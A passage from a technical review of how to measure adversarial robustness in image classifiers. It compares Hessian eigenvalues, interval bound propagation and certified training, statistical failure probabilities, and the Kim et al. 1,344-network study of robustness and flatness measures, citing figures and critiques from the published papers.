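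Because of the weighting by probabilities, the largest eigenvalue depends on the scale of the output scores, even though the distance to the boundary doesn't. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇g‖², where g is the margin and p is the probability of the correct class. For the linear classifier with margin 1 and gradient length 5, p is 0.73 and the eigenvalue is 4.9. Multiplying both output scores by 10 changes no decision and leaves the distance to the boundary at 1/5. But p rises to 0.99995 and the eigenvalue falls to 0.11, so the classifier looks about 43 times less sensitive. A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant stays the same, because the factor of 10 cancels.

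Zhang and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with one adversarially trained on CW examples. The average eigenvalue fell by 65.55%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of CW fell by a similar 68.39%. The success rate of PGD, which they had not used in training, fell by only 12.67% and was still 86.67%. The measure thus improved in line with the training attack while the model remained very vulnerable to a held-out one. (PGD had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, whereas CW penalises ℓ2 distance, so the perturbation set also changed.)

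They also compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained on CW examples:

| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The average reciprocal ranks the networks exactly as CW does (tau = 1.00) but agrees less with PGD (tau = 0.67). For the average eigenvalue, tau is 0.67 with CW and 0.33 with PGD. Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD results because training used a different attack, but that makes those results more relevant to predicting robustness to unseen attacks.

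The highest correlations in the paper, between 0.80 and 0.95, are between the reciprocal and a Lipschitz-based estimate on individual images. Both are computed from the same network's gradients, so their agreement isn't evidence about attacks. The attack experiments described here use 20-step PGD and CW. They don't include AutoAttack, an adaptive attack or a deliberately masked model.

The measure also takes more time than the attack it might replace. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, computing the eigenvalues took about three times as long as running 20-step PGD on the same number of images.

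## Guaranteed bounds and failure probabilities tracked during training

CLEVER and similar estimates can place the nearest adversarial example too far away, and an attack can miss it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten 8 that a small network classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set (ε = 0.1) found a version that the network classified as a 2.

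Certified training computes a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss over all perturbations in the set, then updates the weights to reduce that limit. This replaces the attack, which gives only a lower limit. Computing the upper limit also shows which images in the batch the network provably classifies correctly, so a developer can log certified accuracy with almost no extra computation.

### Interval bound propagation

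The cheapest such bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value:

1. Replace each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, turn the centres μ and half-widths r of the incoming intervals into new ones: μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
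3. At a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtract the highest possible score of each wrong class. If every difference is positive, no perturbation in the set can cause an error.

For training, Gowal and colleagues feed these worst-case scores into the usual cross-entropy loss and mix the result with the loss on clean images:

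loss = κ · L(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

Training with IBP starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training.

### A robust input without a certificate

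IBP can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Take an invented network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so the margin is never below 0.5 and the input is robust. But IBP bounds each term separately. Each ReLU's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The margin could only be that low if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but IBP doesn't rule this out, so it can't certify the input.

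Wong and Kolter derive a tighter bound in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They enclose all the outputs an attacker could reach in a convex region and look for its worst point. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper edge of the region is the straight line from 0 to 1. In the example, the first term is therefore at most (1 + x)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These always add up to 1, so the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. Finding the worst point means solving a linear program, and they save time by using its dual, in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound.

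Complete verification gives an exact answer, given enough time. Current verifiers mostly use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs exactly 0, and even IBP gives a minimum of 0.5. The case between −1 and 0 is the same with the ReLUs' roles reversed. A real network can have thousands of such units, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

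Surprisingly, the loosest bound, IBP, tends to be the best to train with. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness of the IBP loss. IBP is also much faster. On the same MNIST network, it took 3.5 seconds per epoch, while a later version of Wong and Kolter's approach, designed to scale better, took two minutes.

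### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds for every attack within the perturbation set, including adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gradient masking can't invalidate it, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack finding an adversarial example. The certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations or other kinds of change, such as rotations.

A certificate also applies only to the input that the verifier checked. For new inputs, certified accuracy is an ordinary statistical estimate. With 10,000 test images, its standard error is at most half a percentage point if the new images come from the same source and nobody used the test images to tune the training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that tuning on the test set is common in this field. When the researchers tuned on separate validation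 images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. Each published certificate is still valid, but the published averages are probably too high for new images.

A developer can also run the bound on each new input. An attacked image and its original lie within ε of each other, so if the network provably gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the image it received, it gives that answer for the original too. Wong and Kolter point out that this check would flag every adversarial example in the test set, along with some harmless images. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an IBP-trained network by Gowal and colleagues had a clean error of 1.06% and a verified error of 2.23%, so false alarms would affect about 1.2% of the images it classifies correctly.

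### Reading certified accuracy during training

Unlike accuracy under the training attack, certified accuracy can't overstate robustness on the images checked, but it can greatly understate it. It can also rise merely because the bound has tightened, so a rise doesn't show how much robustness itself has improved. Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional points and plotted its IBP bounds alongside the outputs it could actually produce. The bounds were very loose at first and tightened during training.

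While the training schedule is still raising ε, certified accuracy on the training batch refers to a different perturbation set at each epoch, so it can fall even if the network is improving. To get a curve that is comparable across epochs, a developer has to compute the bound separately at the target ε. On 1,000 validation images, this takes the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes, compared with 10,000 gradient computations for ten-step PGD.

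Some newer methods don't produce a certificate during training. SABR, for example, applies IBP to a smaller box around an adversarial example instead of to the whole perturbation set. The resulting networks are often more accurate, but the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### The probability of failure under random perturbation

A bound that fails to certify an image gives no indication of how common adversarial examples are around it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated this directly, as the probability that a random perturbation from the ball changes the network's answer:

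I = P(margin at x + δ ≤ 0), with δ uniform in the ball

This probability is usually far too small to measure by simple sampling. If it were one in a million, 10,000 random points would probably include no failures. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They draw random points, keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and copy these until the sample is back to full size. They move each copy around at random without letting its margin rise above the highest margin among the points they kept, and repeat. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about six rounds. If the estimate drops below e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹), they stop and treat it as zero.

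They checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found a violation for all 172, whereas simple sampling with ten billion points missed eight.

Webb and colleagues then tracked the probability during training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs in the ordinary way and for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's loss, raising the training ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of these. At various epochs they estimated the failure probability for 50 test images at three perturbation sizes:

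- At ε = 0.1, most images already had a negligible failure probability before certified training began.
- At ε = 0.2, the failure probabilities fell during certified training.
- At ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs.

Wong and Kolter's bound could show much less of this. Its memory use depends on how many ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs, and early in training there were too many for the computation to fit in the GPU's memory. Certified accuracy was therefore available only at ε = 0.1 and only from epoch 32. The decline at ε = 0.3 had started by then, and certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 couldn't have revealed it at any epoch.

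Where both measures exist, the certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust images, because every certified image is robust. The share with negligible failure probability is an upper bound, because an image with a measurable failure probability is not robust. With only 50 images, either share has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The experiment doesn't include PGD or any other attack, so it can't show whether a checkpoint with lower failure probabilities would have withstood attacks better.

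### Why a tiny probability does not rule out an attack

An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. Suppose that a linear classifier's margin on an MNIST image depends on all 784 pixels, with weights of the same size w. One FGSM step then lowers the margin by 784εw, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. A random perturbation moves some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so most of the effect cancels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it lowers the margin by at least a fraction c of the maximum is no more than

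exp(−784c²/2) = exp(−392c²)

If the margin is 80% of the maximum drop, the failure probability is about e⁻²⁵¹. The method of Webb and colleagues would treat this as zero, yet FGSM would find an adversarial example in one step.

Even much more fragile images can look safe. If the margin is only a tenth of the maximum drop, an attacker needs just over a tenth of the permitted ε, but a random perturbation of full size succeeds less than once in a million attempts. Webb and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend their measure mainly for failures that arise by chance. The measure could still serve as a warning during training, since a high failure probability proves that adversarial examples exist.

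### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

For networks trained to be certifiable, the guarantee is now fairly close to accuracy under attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduce AD-CERT, which trains a network on an IBP bound while also matching its outputs to those of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. They used complete verification with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for the teachers:

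| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
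| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Worst-case accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. For AD-CERT at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these differ by less than one point. For the teacher they differ by 42 points, so the certified figure is nearly useless as a prediction. The guarantee also has a drawback, since the certified network did worse than its teacher under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 settings and on Tiny ImageNet.

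The zeros for the teachers are based on only ten images each. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255 and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. If the true rate were 17.4%, a random sample of ten images would include no certified ones about 15% of the time. In any case, low certified accuracy isn't evidence of vulnerability. Wong and colleagues verified the small PGD-trained MNIST network exactly and found it highly robust at ε = 0.1.

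Progress at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of images in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues later reached 35.35%, half a percentage point below AD-CERT, just by tuning plain IBP better. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, had already reached 40.39%.

### Choosing between networks by certified accuracy

In practice, developers have to use a fast bound to log certified accuracy during training, whereas published results usually come from complete verification. For networks trained with plain IBP, the two can be close. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues found a verified error of 68.44% with IBP bounds and 67.96% with a complete verifier. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 55.88% against 49.98%.

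For newer methods the fast bound can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four published configurations on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and tested them with fast verification and with an attack:

| Training method | Certified accuracy, fast verification | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |

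CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound for part of training, and MTL-IBP adds an adversarial loss to the IBP loss. SABR ranks last by the fast bound, but the original SABR network had a certified accuracy of 62.84% with complete verification. The IBP and CROWN-IBP networks here cannot reach that figure, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, and theirs is below 62.84%. A developer who chose a training method by the fast bound would have rejected the two most robust networks.

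Complete verification doesn't always rank methods in the same order as attacks either. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with two other distillation methods in three settings. Certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy gave the same order for only three of the nine pairs of methods, and their rankings on Tiny ImageNet were reversed. De Palma's results for eight methods show better agreement, with a Kendall's tau of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet. Four of the methods are improved versions of the other four, which probably explains much of the agreement.

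Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also be highest at different training settings. When De Palma increased the weight on matching the teacher at 2/255, accuracy under attack rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked lower, and at a smaller weight, with fast verification than with complete verification. A developer who relied on the fast bound would therefore have chosen too small a weight to maximize either accuracy under attack or certified accuracy under complete verification.

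## A test of robustness measures on 1,344 trained models

When a study ranks only eight or 14 training methods, a measure can do well by chance and then do badly on another small set of networks. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed 17 measures on each to find out which ones predict the robust generalization gap, the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images. "Unseen" here therefore means new images. The attack is ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 throughout, and many of the networks had also trained against ten-step attacks.

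### Eight training choices

The networks cover every combination of these options:

| Training choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | Ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without adversarial weight perturbation |
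| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Random crops and flips | No or yes |
| Extra training data | No or yes |
| Early stopping | No or yes |

MART is a version of adversarial training that focuses on misclassified images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights in a harmful direction before each update, so that the network learns to tolerate small changes to its weights as well as its input. Ordinary training uses no attack, so there are seven combinations of method and attack steps. Including the other settings gives 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 combinations, and one network was trained for each.

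The gap ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood PGD on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images.

### Five families of measures

Kim and colleagues sorted the measures into five families:

| Family | Example | What the example measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Path norm | Sum of the outputs when every weight is squared and every input value is 1 |
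| Margin | Probability margin | Probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability |
| Smoothness | Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in output that PGD finds, divided by the size of the perturbation |
| Flatness | Estimated sharpness | Rise in the loss after a small harmful change to the weights |
| Gradient norm | Input-gradient norm | Length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels |

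They computed the measures on the training images, using both clean images and PGD examples for eight of them. The margin family also includes cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%.

Boundary thickness, another margin measure, describes how gradually a network's prediction changes along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. It is the length of the part of the line where the probability of the original class minus the probability of the adversarial example's class lies between 0 and 0.75. If the line has length 1 and this difference falls steadily from 0.9 to −0.9, the thickness is 0.75/1.8, or about 0.42. A network that switched abruptly between the two classes would have a thickness close to zero. Earlier work had linked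 thin boundaries to poor robustness and large gaps.

### Varying one choice or holding it fixed

A single rank correlation over all 1,344 networks can hide what happens in smaller groups, so Kim and colleagues also used two kinds of average. Both use Kendall's tau between a measure and the gap:

- ψ for a training choice is the average tau over groups of networks that differ only in that choice.
- π for a training choice is the average tau over groups of networks that share the same option for that choice and differ in everything else.

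For batch size, ψ compares four networks at a time, while π compares all 336 networks with a batch size of 32, then all 336 with a batch size of 64, and so on. Jiang and colleagues introduced ψ for ordinary training, and π is new.

The two can disagree because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here are six invented networks:

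| Extra data | Batch size | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 64 | 1 | 30 points |
| No | 128 | 2 | 35 points |
| No | 256 | 3 | 40 points |
| Yes | 64 | 4 | 5 points |
| Yes | 128 | 5 | 10 points |
| Yes | 256 | 6 | 15 points |

If only the batch size varies, a higher measure always goes with a larger gap, so tau is 1. If only the data varies, a higher measure always goes with a smaller gap, so tau is −1. Across all six networks, six pairs are in the same order and nine are in the opposite order, so tau is −0.2. All three values are correct, but a developer choosing a batch size needs the first, and one deciding whether to collect more data needs the second.

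Something similar happens with the real networks. One of the weight-norm measures sums the logarithms of the layers' squared weight norms. Its value is roughly 50 to 100 for a ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a WideResNet-28-10, whatever the network's gap, so differences in the measure across architectures mostly reflect the architecture. Its overall tau is only 0.18, but its π for architecture is 0.37.

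### Which measures went with the gap

These are the overall values of tau for some of the measures. The middle column compares only networks with nearly the same cross-entropy on PGD examples (in bins 0.1 wide), and the last column replaces the gap with robust accuracy on test images:

| Measure, on training images | Gap | Gap, at similar PGD loss | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on PGD examples | −0.78 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
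| Probability margin on PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The two best predictors have the opposite direction from what one might expect. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on adversarial examples and raise the margin, but networks that did this well on training images had larger gaps. (In their list of key findings, Kim and colleagues call the margin's correlation negative, but their results show a strong positive one.)

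Boundary thickness did not predict the gap across all networks, but it did among networks from standard adversarial training, the only kind used in the study that proposed the measure. Boundary thickness also had a tau of −0.50 among networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on PGD examples, a limit that excludes networks with little robustness even on training images.

The averages vary a lot between groups. For cross-entropy on PGD examples, ψ ranges from −0.58 to −0.86 depending on the training choice, with standard deviations from 0.15 to 0.72. For boundary thickness, ψ is always close to zero, with standard deviations from 0.45 to 1.00. Kim and colleagues conclude that no measure predicts the gap perfectly.

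Some of this spread is unavoidable, however. The number of attack steps has only two options, so each group has two networks and tau can only be 1 or −1. The average for cross-entropy is −0.86, so tau is −1 for about 93% of pairs and 1 for the other 7%. The standard deviation of such a mixture has to be 0.51, which is the reported value. A measure that is right in about 93% of comparisons is quite good, even though a standard deviation of 0.51 looks large.

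The spread of π is more informative because each of its groups has well over a hundred networks. For cross-entropy on PGD examples, π is −0.78 ± 0.01 when the architecture is fixed and −0.58 ± 0.39 when the training method is fixed. A likely reason for the larger spread is that ordinary training leaves almost no robustness on any images, so the gaps of the 192 networks trained that way are all close to zero and their order is mostly noise.

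### What the gap contains

The PGD loss on training images is low when the network classifies attacked training images correctly and with confidence, so it nearly measures robust accuracy on training images, one of the two accuracies whose difference is the gap. If that accuracy varies much more across models than the one on test images, any measure of training performance will predict the gap, even if it contains no information about test images.

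Suppose robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points on training images and 5 points on test images, and the two are independent. The variance of the gap between them is then 400 + 25 = 425. Training accuracy alone accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of that variance, but for none of the variance in test accuracy.

The regressions by Kim and colleagues come close to this pattern. The researchers predicted the gap from cross-entropy on PGD examples plus one other measure, using only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5. Each pair explained between 86% and 91% of the variance in the gap. For robust test accuracy, the share fell to between 4% and 48%. With the input-gradient norm as the second measure, the share was 91% for the gap and 9% for robust test accuracy.

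*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) allows a more direct check on another set of networks. It lists training and test errors under AutoAttack for 19 ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. In these results, Kendall's tau between robust accuracy on training images and the gap between training and test robust accuracy is 0.91, while tau between robust accuracy on training images and on test images is −0.51. So robust training accuracy closely predicts the gap in this set, but the networks that did best on training images tended to do worse on test images.

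The sign of that second correlation depends on which networks are compared. Kim and colleagues found that networks with a lower PGD loss on training images had higher robust test accuracy. Their set includes ordinary networks and others with little robustness on either training or test images, so training performance helps distinguish robust networks from non-robust ones. The 19 networks of Stutz and colleagues were all adversarially trained, mostly to the last epoch, and differ mainly in how much they overfitted.

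The PGD loss may be more useful for checking whether a network falls within a target range than for ranking networks. The networks with high robust test accuracy mostly had a cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images. A higher loss suggests that the network has not learned to withstand the attack, and a much lower one suggests that it has overfitted. Tau only measures how steadily one quantity rises or falls with another, so it doesn't capture this pattern. A developer who trains with PGD could check the loss without extra computation, though the range comes from one dataset at one value of ε.

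### Input gradients at a similar loss

Kim and colleagues consider the input-gradient norm the most reliable measure because it still predicted the gap among networks with a similar PGD loss, with a tau of −0.35, the strongest of the measures they tried. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, although other researchers had proposed making the gradients smaller to improve robustness.

This may be partly because very confident networks have small cross-entropy gradients, so a network that has memorised its training images has a tiny gradient on them. But confidence on clean images can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy on clean images had a tau of only 0.03 in the same comparison.

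Networks with a similar PGD loss probably have similar robust accuracy on training images, so a smaller gap mostly means higher robust accuracy on test images. Within these groups, larger gradients should therefore go with more robustness to new inputs. Across all 1,344 networks, they go with slightly less (tau with test accuracy is −0.17), which looks like another case of Simpson's paradox. A developer could use the gradient norm to choose between two networks with the same training loss, but not between two networks in general. Even at the same training loss, a tau of −0.35 means that the network with the larger gradient norm has the smaller gap in only about two pairs out of three.

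Combining measures helped a little. Among networks with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, a formula using both the input-gradient norm and the PGD loss had a tau of 0.81 with the gap. In absolute value, this is only 0.05 higher than the tau for the PGD loss alone, which was −0.76 on the same networks. Kim and colleagues instead present the result as an improvement of 0.18 over the gradient norm alone.

### A stronger attack and other networks

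Kim and colleagues used PGD because they estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs. But they computed the gap with both attacks for 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and the two gaps were almost linearly related, with two exceptions.

This doesn't show that PGD gives the right accuracy, because the gap stays the same if PGD overstates accuracy equally on training and test images. For example, a network with 80% training and 52% test accuracy under PGD, and 75% and 47% under AutoAttack, has a gap of 28 points under both attacks. The check also covers only models that met RobustBench's rules, which exclude many defences with masked gradients.

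They then computed the measures on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and models trained on artificially generated images. The input-gradient norm, probability margin and cross-entropy still correlated with the gap on all three datasets. For CIFAR-100, the path norm had an overall tau of only 0.09, but an average of 0.55 among models with the same architecture. The published models don't come with full training records, so it is hard to rule out similar effects from differences in training.

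### Flatness in weight space

The measures in this comparison were computed on finished networks, and only early stopping, among the eight choices, concerns the length of training. Stutz and colleagues tracked a measure during training. They tested whether a network generalizes better when its robust loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The loss on test images reaches its minimum at slightly different weights than the loss on training images, which should do little harm if the minimum found in training is flat.

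Their main measure, average-case flatness, is the average rise in the loss on adversarial examples after a random change to the weights:

flatness = E_ν[ max over δ of L(w + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y)

Here w stands for the weights and ν for the random change, which may be up to half as large as the weights in each layer. A lower value means a flatter loss. The measure uses new adversarial examples after each change, because examples made for the original weights would understate the loss.

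The size of the change has to be relative to the size of the weights. Stutz and colleagues scaled a network's weights up and down without affecting its robustness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights) was 1,990 for the original network, 505 for the scaled-up version and 7,936 for the scaled-down one. By that measure, the scaled-down network is about 16 times sharper than the scaled-up one. Average-case flatness stays the same because the permitted change scales with the weights.

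They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs against seven-step PGD and lowered the learning rate at epochs 60, 90 and 120. Robust loss on test images was lowest around epoch 60. After that it rose and the loss surface became less flat, while the loss on training images kept falling. Early stopping therefore selects a network that is more robust and has a flatter loss surface.

This is good evidence that flatness tracks robust overfitting within a run, but flatness changed together with the test loss and not clearly before it. It was also measured mainly on test images, on which a developer could measure robust accuracy directly with much less computation. The version of flatness that Kim and colleagues used requires one PGD attack on the original network and ten more on altered copies, and the first attack already gives robust accuracy.

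Flatness measured on training images would be more useful because it needs no validation set. Stutz and colleagues report that it is also a good indicator of robust loss on test images, but they show this by comparing finished networks.

### Flatness across training methods

Across all their networks, the correlation between average-case flatness and robust loss on test images was 0.85. For worst-case flatness, which looks for the most harmful change to the weights instead of a random one, it was 0.54. These are some of the networks, with robust errors under AutoAttack:

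| Training | Test error | Training error | Average-case flatness | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 54.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 54.6% |

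Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima, and label smoothing trains the network to give less confident answers. Both made the loss much flatter than standard adversarial training did, but Entropy-SGD lowered the test error by four points, while label smoothing lowered it by less than two.

Loss and error can diverge like this because reducing a network's confidence in its wrong answers lowers the loss without correcting them. Many overfitted networks give wrong answers with such high confidence that their robust loss exceeds 2.3, the approximate cross-entropy of guessing at random among ten classes. The correlation of 0.85 with robust loss therefore overstates how well flatness predicts accuracy under attack. For the 19 training methods, Kendall's tau between flatness and test error under AutoAttack is 0.49. Robust error on training images predicts this test error about as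 well, with a tau of −0.51.

Flatness at the end of training also barely predicts how well the best checkpoint performs. For the same 19 methods, its tau with the test error after early stopping is −0.11. Final flatness mostly reflects how much robustness the run has lost since its peak. The test errors are measured on 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and many of the methods are too close to rank reliably.

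### Why the two studies disagree

Kim and colleagues measured average-case flatness and found that sharper networks had smaller gaps (tau = −0.36), but across the 19 methods Stutz and colleagues studied, sharper networks had larger gaps (tau = 0.67).

The disagreement is mostly about the gap. When Kim and colleagues used robust test accuracy as the target, tau was −0.42, so flatter networks tended to be more robust, as Stutz and colleagues had found. The two results can both hold if many networks have a sharp robust loss and little robustness on any images, because such networks combine high sharpness with low robust test accuracy and a small gap. Leaving out networks with a PGD loss above 1.5 weakened the correlation with the gap from −0.36 to −0.15, which fits this explanation, although the correlation stayed negative.

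Some of the other flatness measures also measure something different. Estimated sharpness is computed by searching for a harmful change to the weights with a fixed total length of 0.1, so it depends on the scale of the weights. It also depends on how well the network fits the training images. Among networks trained without early stopping and with a PGD loss of at most 1.5, those with the lowest estimated sharpness had large gaps. An overfitted network has very small losses and gradients on its training images, so a small change to the weights may barely affect its loss. The random changes that Stutz and colleagues use are much larger and may reach weights at which the overfitting shows. With early stopping, the correlation between estimated sharpness and the gap was close to zero.

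Later papers don't always keep these distinctions. *Complexity Matters* (2024) fairly cites the comparison by Kim and colleagues as evidence that none of these measures is comprehensive, but it describes the flatness measured by Stutz and colleagues as flatness around the input data, when they measured it around the weights. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work for a link between flatter minima and robust generalization but doesn't mention the contrary result.

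Research on ordinary generalization, without an attacker, has also produced more favorable results. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure based on the Hessian that reliably estimates the generalization gap for networks that are not too confident. Robustly overfitted networks are often very confident in their wrong answers on adversarial examples, so the result may not apply to them. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that its measure correlates with the ordinary generalization gap in several architectures, more strongly as label noise increases.

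### Averages that hide failures

Averages over many networks are a weak test of a measure, even without an attacker. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) tested 24 measures on ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They compared pairs of training settings that differed in only one respect, such as depth, width or learning rate, and counted how often each measure was wrong about whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink. They then judged each measure by its worst pair of settings instead of its average over all pairs.

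Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. A measure can fail this way and still have a low average error. If it is always right for nine pairs and always wrong for a tenth, its average error is only 10%, but a developer deciding between the two settings in the tenth pair would do better choosing at random.

Kim and colleagues would have strengthened their comparison of robustness measures by following Dziugaite and colleagues, who trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting and discarded pairs of settings whose gaps were too similar to tell apart. For changes in width, only 328 of 4,000 pairs remained. Kim and colleagues trained one network for each combination, so their values of tau include many comparisons that another random seed might have reversed.

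Dziugaite and colleagues also trained every network until it reached the same loss and made no errors on the training images. The gap between training and test error then equals the test error, and a measure can't predict it just by measuring training performance. Kim and colleagues considered this approach but found it difficult for adversarial training, because TRADES and MART minimise different losses. They instead grouped the networks by PGD loss, and most of the correlations within those groups were close to zero.

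### Measures that move when the network does not

*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) calls a measure fragile if a small change in training changes it drastically but barely changes test error. One of its main examples is the path norm, which did fairly well in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with different numbers of training images. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the path norm was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

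Kim and colleagues trained all 1,344 networks with SGD and the same schedule of learning-rate cuts, so their results would not reveal this problem. The path norm's tau of 0.63 among networks with a PGD loss of at most 1.5 might not hold with a different optimiser.

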